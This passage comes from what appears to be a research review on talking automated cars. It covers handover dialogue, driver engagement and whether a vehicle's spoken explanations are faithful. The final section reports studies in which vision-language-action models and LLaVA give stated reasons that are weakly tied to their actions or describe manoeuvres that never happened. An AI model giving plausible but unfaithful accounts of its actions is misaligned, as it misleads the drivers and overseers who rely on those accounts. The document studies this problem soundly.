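The study had six participants and no drive without the remarks for comparison, so it cannot show that the remarks caused the change. The drivers had also had half an hour to get used to the car, and many felt sick in the bends, which may have made them more willing to give up control. If the remarks did cause the change, that is a problem for the lesson model, because trust grew during a drive full of mistakes, and it was an operator looking at a screen, not the car, who spotted the person behind the tree. A vehicle that names every pedestrian it detects, as a learner might, could gain more trust than it deserves.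 Sirkin and colleagues suggest leaving such remarks out if the aim is to keep drivers alert to the car's shortcomings.

### Two people sharing one car

Clark, Stanton and Revell, at the University of Southampton, replaced the hidden operator with a second driver. For their 2019 paper, *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, they recruited 40 people and paired them with strangers in a simulator with two steering wheels and two sets of pedals. One person in each pair drove, playing the part of the automation, while the other read. About once a minute, the experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder, and the driver then had to hand over control using only speech.

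Each pair began and ended with a free round, in which they could say what they liked, and tried four set methods in between. Two of the methods used a checklist called HazLanFueSEA, which stands for hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and action. The person driving began by telling the other to put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. The driver then described nearby vehicles, the car's lane, miles of fuel remaining, speed and distance to the exit, and what the new driver had to do next, such as moving left to leave the motorway.

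The table shows the four methods and what people wrote about them afterwards, with the number of comments on each theme.

| Method | What happens | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The current driver gives each item and the new driver repeats it | Safe (9), efficient (3) | Frustrating (9), inefficient (8), unnecessary (6) |
| Guided questioning | The current driver asks about each item, such as what is in the left lane | Safe (8), efficient (2) | Inefficient (8), frustrating (5) |
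| Open questioning | The new driver asks whatever they want to know | Personal (10), safe (6), efficient (3) | Inefficient (3), frustrating (3), hard work (2) |
| Countdown | The new driver has 60 seconds and gets no information | Efficient (6), self-paced (3) | Unsafe (8), stressful (7) |

Guided questioning is the method most like a driving instructor's. People rated both checklist methods as harder work and less usable than open questioning or the countdown. They were also more satisfied with open questioning than with either checklist method. The countdown matched open questioning on workload, though one participant said they felt so rushed that they didn't always check everything.

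In the first five seconds after taking control, drivers also moved from side to side faster after guided questioning than after read-back or open questioning. The method made no difference to how their speed changed. Clark and colleagues suggest that drivers had been searching the road for answers, which none of the other methods required. The faster sideways movement may be acceptable if drivers learned more about the traffic from searching, but the experiment didn't measure situation awareness.

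Most clearly, people learned to tell each other more. In the first round where they could choose their method, 85 percent of handovers consisted of a notice and a confirmation, with no information about the road. By the last round that had fallen to 30 percent, and people often combined methods. Nobody chose read-back when they had a choice.

### Asking or answering

*An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control*, the trial by Brown, Revell, Stanton and others mentioned earlier, was less encouraging about conversation. It tested four interfaces on drivers from a wide range of ages. The drivers accepted the plain countdown most readily, followed by the interface that asked them questions about the drive. Having to repeat information came last, even with visual and tactile cues to help.

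This means that drivers would probably tolerate a car that quizzes them, as in the lesson model, but wouldn't choose one. However, drivers' acceptance of a system is a poor guide to its safety. Some pupils would prefer a lesson without questions, and the countdown is popular partly because it requires little of drivers.

None of the four interfaces seems to have let the driver ask the questions, which was the most popular method in the Southampton experiment. The two studies are therefore consistent, since drivers dislike having to prove what they know but like having their own questions answered. In the earlier example of a right turn past a parked van, they would probably rather ask "What about behind the van?" than be asked "Where might someone step out?"

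Open questioning relies on the driver to think of the questions. Clark and colleagues point out that the driver may never hear something essential because they didn't ask about it. A sensible compromise would be for the car to state the one or two things the driver must know, then answer questions if there is time.

### How people talk during a handover

Clark, Large and colleagues (2023), mostly from the University of Nottingham, later studied how the 40 people talked in the last free round in *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants*. They labelled each piece of speech by its function, such as asking, advising or acknowledging, then used a statistical method to group 120 handovers by their mix of functions. They found four types of speaker in each role.

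| Role | Type | Handovers | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Information Desk | 47 | Describes the road, unprompted or when asked |
| Automation | Supervisor | 39 | Gives key facts and tells the driver when to take over |
| Automation | Interrogator | 21 | Quizzes the driver, then advises |
| Automation | Converser | 13 | Mixes everything, with less of a goal |
| Driver | Coordinator | 42 | Acknowledges information and says when ready |
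| Driver | Perceiver | 32 | Describes what they see |
| Driver | Inquirer | 29 | Asks about the road and what comes next |
| Driver | Silent Receiver | 17 | Says little beyond being ready |

The Interrogator asks questions, as a driving instructor would, and people took this role in about one in six handovers. Only three of the 21 Interrogators were paired with a Perceiver, the obvious partner, who answers by describing the road. Five were paired with a Silent Receiver. The researchers conclude that a car should be able to adapt to its driver instead of relying on their roles to match.

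These types probably reflect, in part, some people repeating what they had just learned, since everyone had spent the previous half hour or more practising guided questions, open questions and checklists. The types also describe single handovers, and the same person could change type from one handover to the next.

Half of the handovers took longer than 13.5 seconds, a quarter took longer than 22, and the longest took 72 seconds and 19 turns of speech. Handovers with an Information Desk took about twice as long as the rest. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 400 metres in 13.5 seconds. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend something like the Supervisor when time is short, such as when fog closes in, because it ends the conversation by telling the driver to act. They suggest the Information Desk for a routine motorway exit.

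An exchange this long suits a fallback-ready user on a planned takeover, but not a supervising driver whose car has just failed to detect a pedestrian. The researchers suggest that the car could talk in the same ways throughout the journey, so that the driver would already know what was going on. They did not test this, and the participants who were reading had looked away for only a minute or two.

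### A spoken tutor for new systems

*Teaching Drivers about ADAS using Spoken Dialogue* (Rukonić, Mwange and Kieffer, 2022) describes the trial in which the vehicle came closest to acting as a driving instructor. The trial, held in Belgium, tested a voice that taught people about advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) as they drove a simulator. The simulated car kept its lane and controlled its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver supervised. One hidden operator answered questions about the system, and a second gave feedback after the driver had avoided an obstacle.

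The researchers ran four rounds with six drivers each and changed the tutor between rounds. Drivers in the first three rounds were over 50 and already used such systems. In the first round, they drove without the tutor and then with it, and their average score on a true-or-false quiz rose from 53 to 57 percent. In the second round, they had the tutor for both drives, and the average rose from 62 to 74 percent. Rukonić and colleagues say the groups were too small to attribute the higher scores to the tutor. The drivers were also taking a quiz for the second time, which may have raised their scores.

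Most drivers still ended up with a faulty understanding of the system. In the first round, the steering wheel didn't turn in bends while the system was steering, so some people concluded that the car had no lane keeping and kept steering themselves. Nobody asked about the system's minimum operating speed, so nobody learned it from the tutor.

Many drivers didn't know what to ask. In the third round, the researchers had them make a phone call, hoping they would then ask the tutor what they had missed in the traffic. They talked to it even less, and all six said they hadn't realised they were supposed to start the conversation. Conversation picked up only in the fourth round, when a tablet gave them a list of things to find out. The car should probably guide the conversation, as a human instructor plans the lesson for a beginner.

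The fourth group, who were new to these systems, retook their quiz two weeks later, and the researchers took the results as a sign that the knowledge had lasted. It had for the correct statements about the system, but the group's error score on the false ones rose from 3.0 to 3.5. One of the false statements was that the car would stop safely on its own if the driver ignored a takeover request. A supervising driver who believes that is in danger and can't safely test it, so the tutor needed to raise such points itself.

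Drivers generally liked the tutor, but they rated talking to it while driving as fairly demanding. Their most common complaint was that it answered slowly. One disliked its praise for avoiding an accident because it seemed to state the obvious. Several thought the tutor would be handy in a new or hired car but doubted they would use it for long. That isn't a serious problem for a tutor, since people stop taking driving lessons too, but it means the tutor wouldn't keep drivers company through years of supervision.

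### Friendly words without a conversation

Designers sometimes call a voice "conversational" even when the driver doesn't talk with it. Wang (2024) gives an example in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a Virginia Tech dissertation. In a simulated Level 3 car, 24 drivers aged 19 to 33 heard routine messages in two styles. The informative style was terse ("Turning left ahead") and the conversational style was friendlier ("We are turning left"). Takeover requests used the same words in both. Each style came either from a voice alone or from a small humanoid robot.

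Seventeen of the 24 drivers ranked a conversational agent first, and 11 of them chose the one without a robot. Some found the terse voice rude, and one compared it to a back-seat driver. The friendly style led to somewhat smoother driving after takeovers, with less sideways movement in the lane after roadworks. Drivers took over in about 1.4 seconds whichever agent they had.

But drivers understood less of what was happening when the agent was friendly. Wang paused the simulation and asked them questions about the road. They noticed about as much with either style, but with the friendly one they were worse at interpreting what they noticed and predicting what would happen next. Wang suspects that they felt comfortable and left the thinking to the agent. Drivers looked away from the road more often with a robot, yet they scored higher on the same questions, perhaps because they made an effort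 to compensate.

These results show that the version drivers prefer may leave them less able to predict what will happen on the road, even if they steer well after taking over, but they don't show what happens when drivers can reply. Similarly, in a later experiment from the same dissertation, the 39 drivers preferred agents that told them more, but the extra information may have slowed their responses to hazards.

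### What people ask a car

If drivers would rather ask the vehicle questions than answer its questions, it matters what they ask. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected more than 300 questions from 17 people. Participants watched half-minute videos, presented as footage from an automated car in which they were passengers, and typed questions to a hidden person posing as the car. The videos actually came from cars with human drivers, and some showed a crash or a near miss.

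Only about one in six of the questions asked about the car's surroundings or condition. Almost a quarter, such as "Was anyone hurt?", came from people trying to recover their trust after something had gone wrong. A similar share concerned what the car could do and how it worked. Others challenged its decisions or tested a guess about them, as in "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" People usually wanted to follow up an answer, with three or four further questions for each main one.

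Participants had few or no questions about drives in which nothing went wrong, and the researchers left such drives out of their next experiment partly for this reason. Nearly all of a back-up driver's drives are uneventful, and if something did go wrong, the driver's questions would come too late for the answers to help.

The second experiment tested whether answers improve understanding. It divided 83 people into four groups, who watched videos of six crashes or near misses and then took a quiz about each. One group got no explanation. Another could ask questions of GPT-3, an early language model, which had experts' notes on each video. The third read a ready-made explanation, and the fourth read the same explanation and could also ask questions.

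The median score was 57 with no explanation and 58 with answers alone, which was not a significant difference. It was 65 with the ready-made explanation, whether or not people could also ask questions. The answers about the videos were 95 percent accurate, so bad answers don't explain the result. Molaei and colleagues found that only 42 percent of the questions from the group that got answers alone were about the event in the video. Like the drivers in Belgium, people asked about what interested them and missed much of what they needed to know.

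GPT-3 did much worse on general questions about automated cars, getting roughly half of them right. Newer models would probably do better, but that wouldn't help someone who never asks the useful question. The experiment so far supports starting with an explanation and allowing questions afterwards. But it tested this on passengers who typed after the video had ended, when they didn't have to watch the road.

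Passengers may also want a different kind of conversation. In *Talking with Your Car*, Rege, Currano and colleagues (2024) had 12 people, in pairs, talk to a hidden operator in a stationary mock-up of a car that needs no back-up driver. The participants most liked the car as a tour guide, mentor or storyteller. In a car that does need a back-up driver, a good storyteller might be as distracting as the television show was in Tempe.

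### What the trials leave unknown

People were annoyed mostly by speech that took up their time and told them nothing new. They objected to having to repeat a speed they could read for themselves and to being told that they had avoided a crash. A car could avoid much of this by not stating the obvious, but drivers differ over what is obvious. Some of the Southampton drivers wanted a full briefing, while others just wanted to take control.

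A group of six can reveal common problems but easily miss rarer ones. If a way of talking confused one driver in ten, a group of six would contain no confused drivers more than half the time. The Stanford participants were also unusual, since people who improvise or design interfaces for a living may find it easier than most to chat to a car. In the larger trials, the Southampton pairs changed places every minute or so, and Wang's drivers had four takeovers in about seven minutes, so neither group had time to develop the boredom that makes a back-up driver's job hard.

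Hidden operators make a car seem slower to respond than it might be, because software can reply faster than a person can type. In other respects they make it seem more capable. They understand hesitant or half-finished speech, and they can see the whole simulated road, including objects that a real car's sensors might miss. Using them also avoids the hardest engineering problem, which is turning a driver's words into a change in the car's path. The driver who said "You are drifting to the right" was correcting a person who knew what "right" meant, could see the lane and had a steering wheel.

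## Does talking keep the driver engaged in driving?

Several experiments, including one in a real automated vehicle, found that talking to a car makes people less sleepy on a dull drive. But the operator in Tempe was awake and watching television. A conversation would have had to bring her eyes and mind back to the road and keep them there, and there is much less evidence that talking does this.

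### Telling an alert driver from an engaged one

| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness scale | The driver's own rating, such as 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) on the Karolinska scale | Very sleepy people judge their own state badly |
| Physiology | Pupil size, heart rate or brain activity | It doesn't reveal what the driver is attending to |
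| Gaze | Where the eyes point and for how long | People can look at a hazard without realising that they must act |
| Situation-awareness probe | Answers to questions about the road while the simulation is paused | The questions themselves draw attention to the road |
| Staged failure | Whether and when the driver responds to something the car has missed | After one failure, people watch for the next |

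Sleepiness ratings and physiological measurements show how alert a driver is, but gaze, probes and staged failures come closer to measuring engagement. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich measured vigilance with a reaction-time task. They separately measured passive fatigue, which is tiredness from having too little to do.

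Gaze can be hard to interpret. A common measure is the share of time a driver's eyes rest on the centre of the road ahead. A low share may mean that the driver is looking at a phone, but a high share can also be a bad sign. Large, Burnett and colleagues explain in *Driven to Discussion* that tired drivers tend to stare at the centre and neglect signs and cyclists.

A staged failure is the most direct test of engagement. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video and vehicle data to time when the driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. These times show whether a driver who responded late was slow to notice the problem or noticed it and then hesitated.

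### Two minutes with Zoe

The best evidence from a real automated car comes from an Australian study, *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Li and colleagues, 2025). It put 40 people in a Level 3 prototype on a closed rural track, with a safety driver beside them. The participants watched videos for about 35 minutes. Then the safety driver turned the videos off, and the participants had nothing to do for seven three-minute laps.

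On the sixth lap, a voice called Zoe talked with 25 of the 40 drivers for two minutes, while the other 15 heard nothing. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, generated Zoe's words. Zoe asked drivers to describe what they could see or say whether they had noticed any wildlife, and was instructed to stop if it became a distraction.

| Average sleepiness (1 to 9) | Start of drive | Before the conversation | After it |
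|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with Zoe | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Heard nothing | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

Two minutes of talk brought drivers' sleepiness almost back to its starting level, while the other drivers kept getting sleepier. The two changes differed by 1.7 points, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

Whether the conversation itself helped is less clear. The comparison group had silence, so a song or a loud beep might have worked as well. Drivers also gave their last rating soon after the conversation, and Zoe had asked near the start of it whether they felt "alert and engaged", which hints at the desired answer. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

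The evidence about engagement is weaker. On video, drivers looked around more and made fewer restless movements when Zoe prompted them, although some kept yawning. One said that being asked about signs "made me refocus". But the study had no eye tracking, and a driver looking for wildlife on the roadside may not be watching the lane. The researchers staged a sudden takeover on the last lap but did not report its results in the paper.

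Nearly everyone agreed that Zoe would wake drivers up, including people who found it boring. They disagreed about whether they would want it in their own cars, and Cockram and colleagues describe three types of user:

- Safety-first users wanted brief prompts about the road and nothing else. One suggested two or three minutes of talk every 20 minutes.
- Entertainment-seekers wanted music, games or a wider choice of topics. One was annoyed that Zoe wouldn't discuss US politics.
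- Socially oriented users wanted company, and liked the feeling that someone was there to help.

The types overlap, and people moved between them during the drive. Cockram and colleagues suggest letting drivers choose a mode, such as safety only or safety with entertainment. This might stop drivers who are bored by questions about road signs from silencing an agent that asks nothing else. But an entertaining agent may keep drivers awake and happy while they think about politics instead of the road, which could defeat the purpose of the voice.

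### An actor on a dull motorway

*Driven to Discussion* reports an earlier test of the same idea at the University of Nottingham. Large and colleagues had 23 people follow a car at 68 mph along a nearly empty simulated motorway in the early afternoon, when people are naturally drowsy. Each person drove for half an hour alone and half an hour with "Vid", an actor who spoke in a slightly computerised voice and was presented as a prototype digital assistant. Vid started the conversation by offering to set a reminder to buy milk or to steer the driver around congestion.

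After driving with Vid, people rated their sleepiness at 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 after driving alone. Their pupils were wider with Vid, and their position in the lane varied less (a standard deviation of 25 centimetres instead of 28). They also spent less time staring at the centre of the road, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Heart-rate variability, blinking and control of speed did not differ.

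The most striking result is also the least certain. Near the end of the second drive, a pedestrian walked out from behind a car parked on the hard shoulder. Drivers who had been talking to Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator about 170 metres before the parked car on average, while those driving alone did so only after passing it. Each group had only about 11 drivers, too few for the researchers to run a statistical test. The pedestrian also never entered the road, so some drivers may have seen them and decided they didn't need to slow down.

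The researchers also faked a lost signal to silence Vid before the pedestrian appeared, because they didn't want the conversation to distract anyone. The result therefore suggests that people respond better after a conversation, but it can't show how they respond during one.

These drivers were also steering the whole time. Someone who has to steer must look at the road, so keeping them awake does much to keep them engaged. A driver in an automated car doesn't have to steer, so after waking up they can look at a phone instead of the road.

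In a later study by the same research group, *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, Mahajan, Large and colleagues had 24 people do simulated automated driving with and without a voice assistant that talked about the traffic and the road. According to Cockram and colleagues, the assistant played recorded messages every three minutes for half an hour. With the assistant, drivers were less sleepy, had no microsleeps (lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds at most), and were 39 percent more likely to complete a takeover successfully.

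In *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital voice assistant to maintain driver alertness* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues compared drivers who engaged more with the assistant with those who engaged less. The more engaged drivers resumed steering sooner after a takeover request, but they were no more alert and their glances did not differ. This could mean that replying prepares people to act in a way that sleepiness scores don't capture, or that people who react quickly are also more talkative. The researchers also conclude that listening alone helped. This conflicts with the research on pilots that *Driven to Discussion* relies on, according to which conversation keeps people alert only if they take part.

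Either way, these drivers had a takeover request to respond to, which supervising drivers and safety operators often don't.

### Watching the road and still crashing

In three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, researchers at Volvo Cars tested how well people step in without being asked (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Human Factors). The car seemed to drive itself very reliably, but a hidden driver in the back was controlling it. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a message to watch the road, followed by more insistent reminders if they ignored it.

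After half an hour, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers in the two experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues later reanalysed, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

The drivers had time to act. The object first came into view 11 seconds before the car would reach it, then disappeared behind the vehicle ahead and reappeared with about three seconds left. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel during those seconds, about half never steered, and none braked. Telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how soon they steered, and 9 of the 30 drivers given that instruction crashed.

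Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but thought the car would deal with it. In later interviews and questionnaires, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Yet the researchers had told all of them beforehand that it might not respond to objects in the lane, and had given most of them classroom training. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, as well as on looking.

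All 21 crashes happened to the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none to the 26 who reported low trust. However, the researchers asked about trust only after the event, so crashing or avoiding a crash could have influenced the answers.

This is a problem for any conversation that makes drivers trust the car more, as the remarks about pedestrians in the Stanford trial seemed to do. A driver who trusts the car more could be wide awake, looking straight ahead and talking about the rubbish bag, and still wait for the car to steer around it.

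Nobody talked to these drivers about the road during the drive, so the experiment doesn't rule out that doing so would help. Classroom training half an hour earlier may be easier to forget than a question asked during the drive, such as "Would this car stop for a bag in the lane?" A driver who answered yes would reveal the false belief while there was still time to correct it.

Where drivers looked during the uneventful half hour also mattered. About 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road before the object appeared. Conversation might prevent some crashes if it kept drivers looking ahead throughout a long drive, even though watching the object was not enough by itself to prevent a crash.

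Pipkorn and colleagues predict, but haven't tested, that a prompt would make drivers respond sooner and that an earlier prompt would help more. The car would also need to detect a reason to prompt the driver, and this one behaved as if it had not detected the object. A car could perhaps treat the sudden lane change ahead as a warning sign, but that happened only about 3.5 seconds before impact.

### What speech takes from the driver

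*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) cites a comparison of several interfaces in which a voice-based one required the least visual attention. But voice systems can still demand mental effort, which can make drivers worse at noticing hazards.

How much a talking car distracts its driver depends on the conversation. *Assessing Cognitive Demand* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2016) found that talking to a digital assistant was about as demanding as a hands-free phone call, and that both were easier than a memory task in which drivers had to keep recalling earlier digits. That level of demand is still worrying, because a meta-analysis links phone use in manual driving to poorer hazard detection and more collisions.

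Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, review extra tasks of this kind and find that they tend to help people keep watch if they are short and occasional and don't overlap with the watching. For example, truck drivers drove better in a simulator when they had a brief spoken exchange every 15 minutes. Tasks that are continuous and use working memory tend to do harm.

One of their examples from outside driving resembles commentary driving. Air traffic controllers' attention stopped declining when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. Clicking helped even though it was part of the monitoring, perhaps because it took only a moment and made the controllers acknowledge each aircraft.

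### Talk about the road or about breakfast?

Conversation might keep drivers engaged by waking them up, in which case any topic should work, or by directing their attention, in which case talk about the road should work better. Two sets of experiments compared talk about the road with talk about other topics during automated driving, and they reached opposite results.

*How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two experiments by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng at North Carolina State University. In the first, 24 people each took six simulated drives and had to take over during every one. On some drives, the car beeped and presented text questions about the road ("Is the vehicle behind you following at a safe distance?"). On others, the questions were about daily life ("Did you eat breakfast this morning?"), and the rest of the drives had no questions.

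Drivers took over most quickly when they had been answering questions about driving, though questions about daily life also helped. Feng suggests that any question relieved boredom by giving drivers a little more to do, and that the driving questions also made them think about the road. If so, conversation helps by keeping drivers both alert and engaged in driving.

In the second experiment, 24 other people did the same drives and could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They took over worse than the first group in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference.

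This part is the most relevant to Tempe because paid anagrams, like a television show, are a strong temptation. Occasional questions couldn't draw drivers away from them. This suggests that conversation can help a bored driver, but can't regain the attention of one who has already found something more interesting. A driver can answer the question about the car behind with one glance at the mirror and go straight back to the phone.

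Mishler and Chen found that small talk was better. They showed 117 people, mostly students around 20, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. Vehicles kept passing in the opposite lane, and participants had to respond whenever one crossed the centre line. One group heard questions about the road that they could answer only by scanning the scene, another heard general-knowledge questions such as "Is January the first month of the year?", and a third heard none. Rice University's *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer* gives the number of questions as eight over the whole drive.

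Everyone got worse at spotting the hazards over time, but those who heard general-knowledge questions declined less. Questions about the road did not reduce the decline. Mishler and Chen conclude that people find watching both boring and tiring, so an easy question gives them a useful break, while a question about the road adds to their work.

The two results may be compatible. Bai and Feng's participants could do other things during the first experiment, so a question about the road could draw their attention away from a phone. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to do except watch, and the danger always came from the opposite lane, so a question about something elsewhere in the scene could only draw their eyes away from that lane. On this reading, questions about the road help drivers who have stopped watching but interfere with those who are still watching. A car would need to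 detect whether its driver was watching, which a camera could only partly determine.

Neither experiment tested a real conversation, because the questions came at intervals and participants could not correct the car or ask it anything. The hazards in the video were also very different from the rubbish bag on Volvo's track, because participants knew exactly what to look for and that they were supposed to respond.

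### After weeks of uneventful trips

A car's voice is interesting while it is new. One of the Nottingham drivers reported being "almost excited to 'play' with its capabilities", and the anticipation alone may have kept that driver alert. If the car describes the same roundabout every morning, the novelty will wear off and the driver may stop noticing the voice.

No published experiment seems to have lasted long enough to show whether this happens. Zoe spoke for two minutes in a single session. Mishler and Chen's questions were spread over 45 minutes, and Vid's conversation lasted half an hour. Some of Zoe's users said their opinions might change as they got used to it, and one doubted that a person could keep up "a surface-level conversation with the robot" and remain engaged.

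The closest evidence is about attention reminders. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. The drivers learned to respond faster to the car's reminders, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the study. But they also learned the pattern of the reminders and found gaps when they could do other things.

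Drivers who are used to a talking car could do the same, giving quick answers to familiar questions and otherwise ignoring it. They might ignore a car that only narrates its journey sooner than they would ignore Tesla's reminders, because there is no penalty for not listening. Ignoring Tesla's reminders can end with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot. Asking fewer, more varied questions might slow the decline, but that too needs testing over weeks.

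The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) and the University of Utah tracked drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks and examined how their workload, arousal and attentiveness changed as they became familiar with the systems. A similar study of cars that talk would be practical, but nobody seems to have done one.

### The experiment nobody has run

A convincing test would combine a study of that length with a failure like Volvo's. Drivers would use an automated car for several weeks. One group would hear nothing, one would hear one-way narration, one would make small talk and one would discuss the road. All of them could use their phones as usual. Then, on an ordinary trip on a closed track, the car would fail to react to an obstacle and give no warning.

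If drivers who discussed the road avoided the obstacle more often than every other group, that would show that dialogue had kept them engaged. If small talk worked just as well, the benefit would probably have come from alertness. If narration worked just as well, the driver's replies would have added nothing. The researchers would also need to test obstacles both during a conversation and some minutes after one, since talking might help in the long run but distract the driver just as an obstacle appears.

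Nobody has shown that talking keeps the driver engaged in driving. Bai and Feng came closest. They found that questions about driving led to better takeovers than questions about breakfast, but the advantage disappeared once people had a rewarding task on their phones.

Part of the difficulty is that testing this takes many drivers. Suppose that 28 percent of drivers crash when there is no talking, as on Volvo's track, and that talking about the road halves that rate. Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Volvo's three experiments had 106 drivers in total.

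## Is what the vehicle says about itself true?

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the car's messages or a hidden person spoke for it, so the messages were true unless someone deliberately made them false. A real vehicle has to generate its own account of what it is doing, which can be wrong even when it sounds right.

A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the vehicle's action, whereas a plausible one only has to sound right to the listener. In the last few seconds before the Tempe crash, the car slowed from 44.8 to 43.8 mph as Elaine Herzberg crossed the road ahead. According to the NTSB's log, it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. But anyone who saw the camera images and the speed might have explained this as "Slowing for a pedestrian," and the operator would then have had reason to think the car was reacting to Herzberg. An operator who was watching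 could have learned from the faithful explanation, "Slowing for the right turn," that the car was not reacting to her.

A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road. If a car brakes because its software has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, the message "Braking for a child" accurately gives the software's reason but misidentifies the object.

### Fixed messages

In the simplest design, engineers choose a message for each important state of the system and program the car to play it on entering that state. Uber's test car did this with sounds. It alerted the operator before it left its mapped area, when a sudden fault switched the system off, and when it calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision.

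These messages are faithful as long as the state that triggers the message also triggers the action. They can still be false if a bad sensor reading puts the system in the wrong state. They also cover only what the engineers thought to list. Uber's car, for example, had no message for an object that its software kept reclassifying.

### Commentary from a record of the drive

Omeiza and colleagues built a program that turns a record of the traffic and the car's plans into commentary. They modelled it on three hours of video in which a driving instructor talked while driving around London. The instructor usually announced an observation first and then a plan. The program produces sentences in the same order, in four steps:

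1. People label each video frame with what is in the car's lane and the lanes beside it, the state of the traffic light, and what the car will do next.
2. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, uses these labels to predict whether the car is stopping, moving ahead or changing lane to the left or right.
3. The program picks a typical tree from those that voted for the winning action and traces the conditions that led to its vote.
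4. It keeps the conditions that mattered most and turns them into set phrases, such as "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". ("Ego" is the car itself.)

The researchers used 2,755 frames and kept a fifth of them for testing. The forest predicted the right action in 75 percent of the test frames. Because they picked the test frames at random and neighbouring frames look much alike, accuracy might be lower on streets that were not in the training data.

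When the forest gets the action wrong, the program explains the wrong action just as fluently. In one example, the car was changing to the right-hand lane, but the program wrote, "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight". Twenty drivers judged explanations for twelve short clips. On average, 14 of them rated the explanation of a stop as correct, but only about two did so for a change to the right-hand lane.

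The program also calculates how uncertain each explanation is, so a car could withhold uncertain explanations. The mistaken explanation about the lane change had the highest uncertainty of the published examples. But another explanation, that the car was moving left because it planned to move right next, had an uncertainty of zero.

Even a correct sentence from this program describes how the forest reached its prediction, not why the instructor, who was driving, acted. In an automated car, a separate program like this would likewise only infer why the driving software acted. The essay *Cars that Explain* argues against using such stand-in models and proposes taking explanations from the car's own planner, which people must be able to inspect. One such planner, IGP2, predicts both the best manoeuvre and the alternatives, so the car could explain why it turned instead of stopping.

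A model that sees only pictures has even less access to what caused the car's actions. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, showed five driving scenes to LLaVA, an early model that answers questions about images. In one scene, the car was going straight ahead at a junction where a sign banned right turns. LLaVA cited the green light both when asked why the car was going straight and when asked why it was turning right. In all five scenes, it gave reasons for manoeuvres that had not happened.

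At least 18 of the 20 people who judged these false answers recognised each one as wrong, but the researchers had told them what the car was really doing. Newer models would probably handle such questions better. The risk is that a back-up driver asks a question based on an honest mistake and gets an answer that confirms it. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks the car is stopping for a cyclist might ask, "How did you spot that cyclist so early?"

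### Models that write a reason and plan a path

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write a reason such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Such a model seems the ideal source for a spoken explanation because it both writes the reason and drives the car.

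However, the path may not depend on the stated reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some of them derive the text and the path from the same visual features without using the text to plan the path. A practical motive for this design is that reasoning at length in words is too slow for real-time driving.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then the steps of its path in a single sequence. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence, and a separate component then generates the path from the language model's internal state. ORION's planner uses an internal summary instead of the written text.

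In their first test, the researchers left the images alone and edited the model's stated reason to mean something else, so that a reason for stopping became a statement that the path was clear. They then had the model plan again. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. Changing the reason's meaning altered the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did, across models and sets of driving scenes.

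In the second test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They then had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. If a model stops because of a truck, removing the truck should change both the reason and the path. The researchers conclude from the two tests that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to what the models do, although each model has its own shortcomings.

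One advantage of a weak connection between the text and the driving is that the car should still stop for a pedestrian its cameras show, even if the text wrongly describes the path as clear. But a weak connection also means the driver can't rely on the text to learn what the car will do.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a more favourable result for one of these models. In VLADriveBench, a set of tests in a driving simulator, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its actions. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since a reason can influence the vehicle's path and still matter much less than the camera images. ORION's reasoning had no effect in the same tests, which is unsurprising because its planner doesn't use the text. A developer who wants to have such reasons read aloud would have to test each model separately, and probably each new version.

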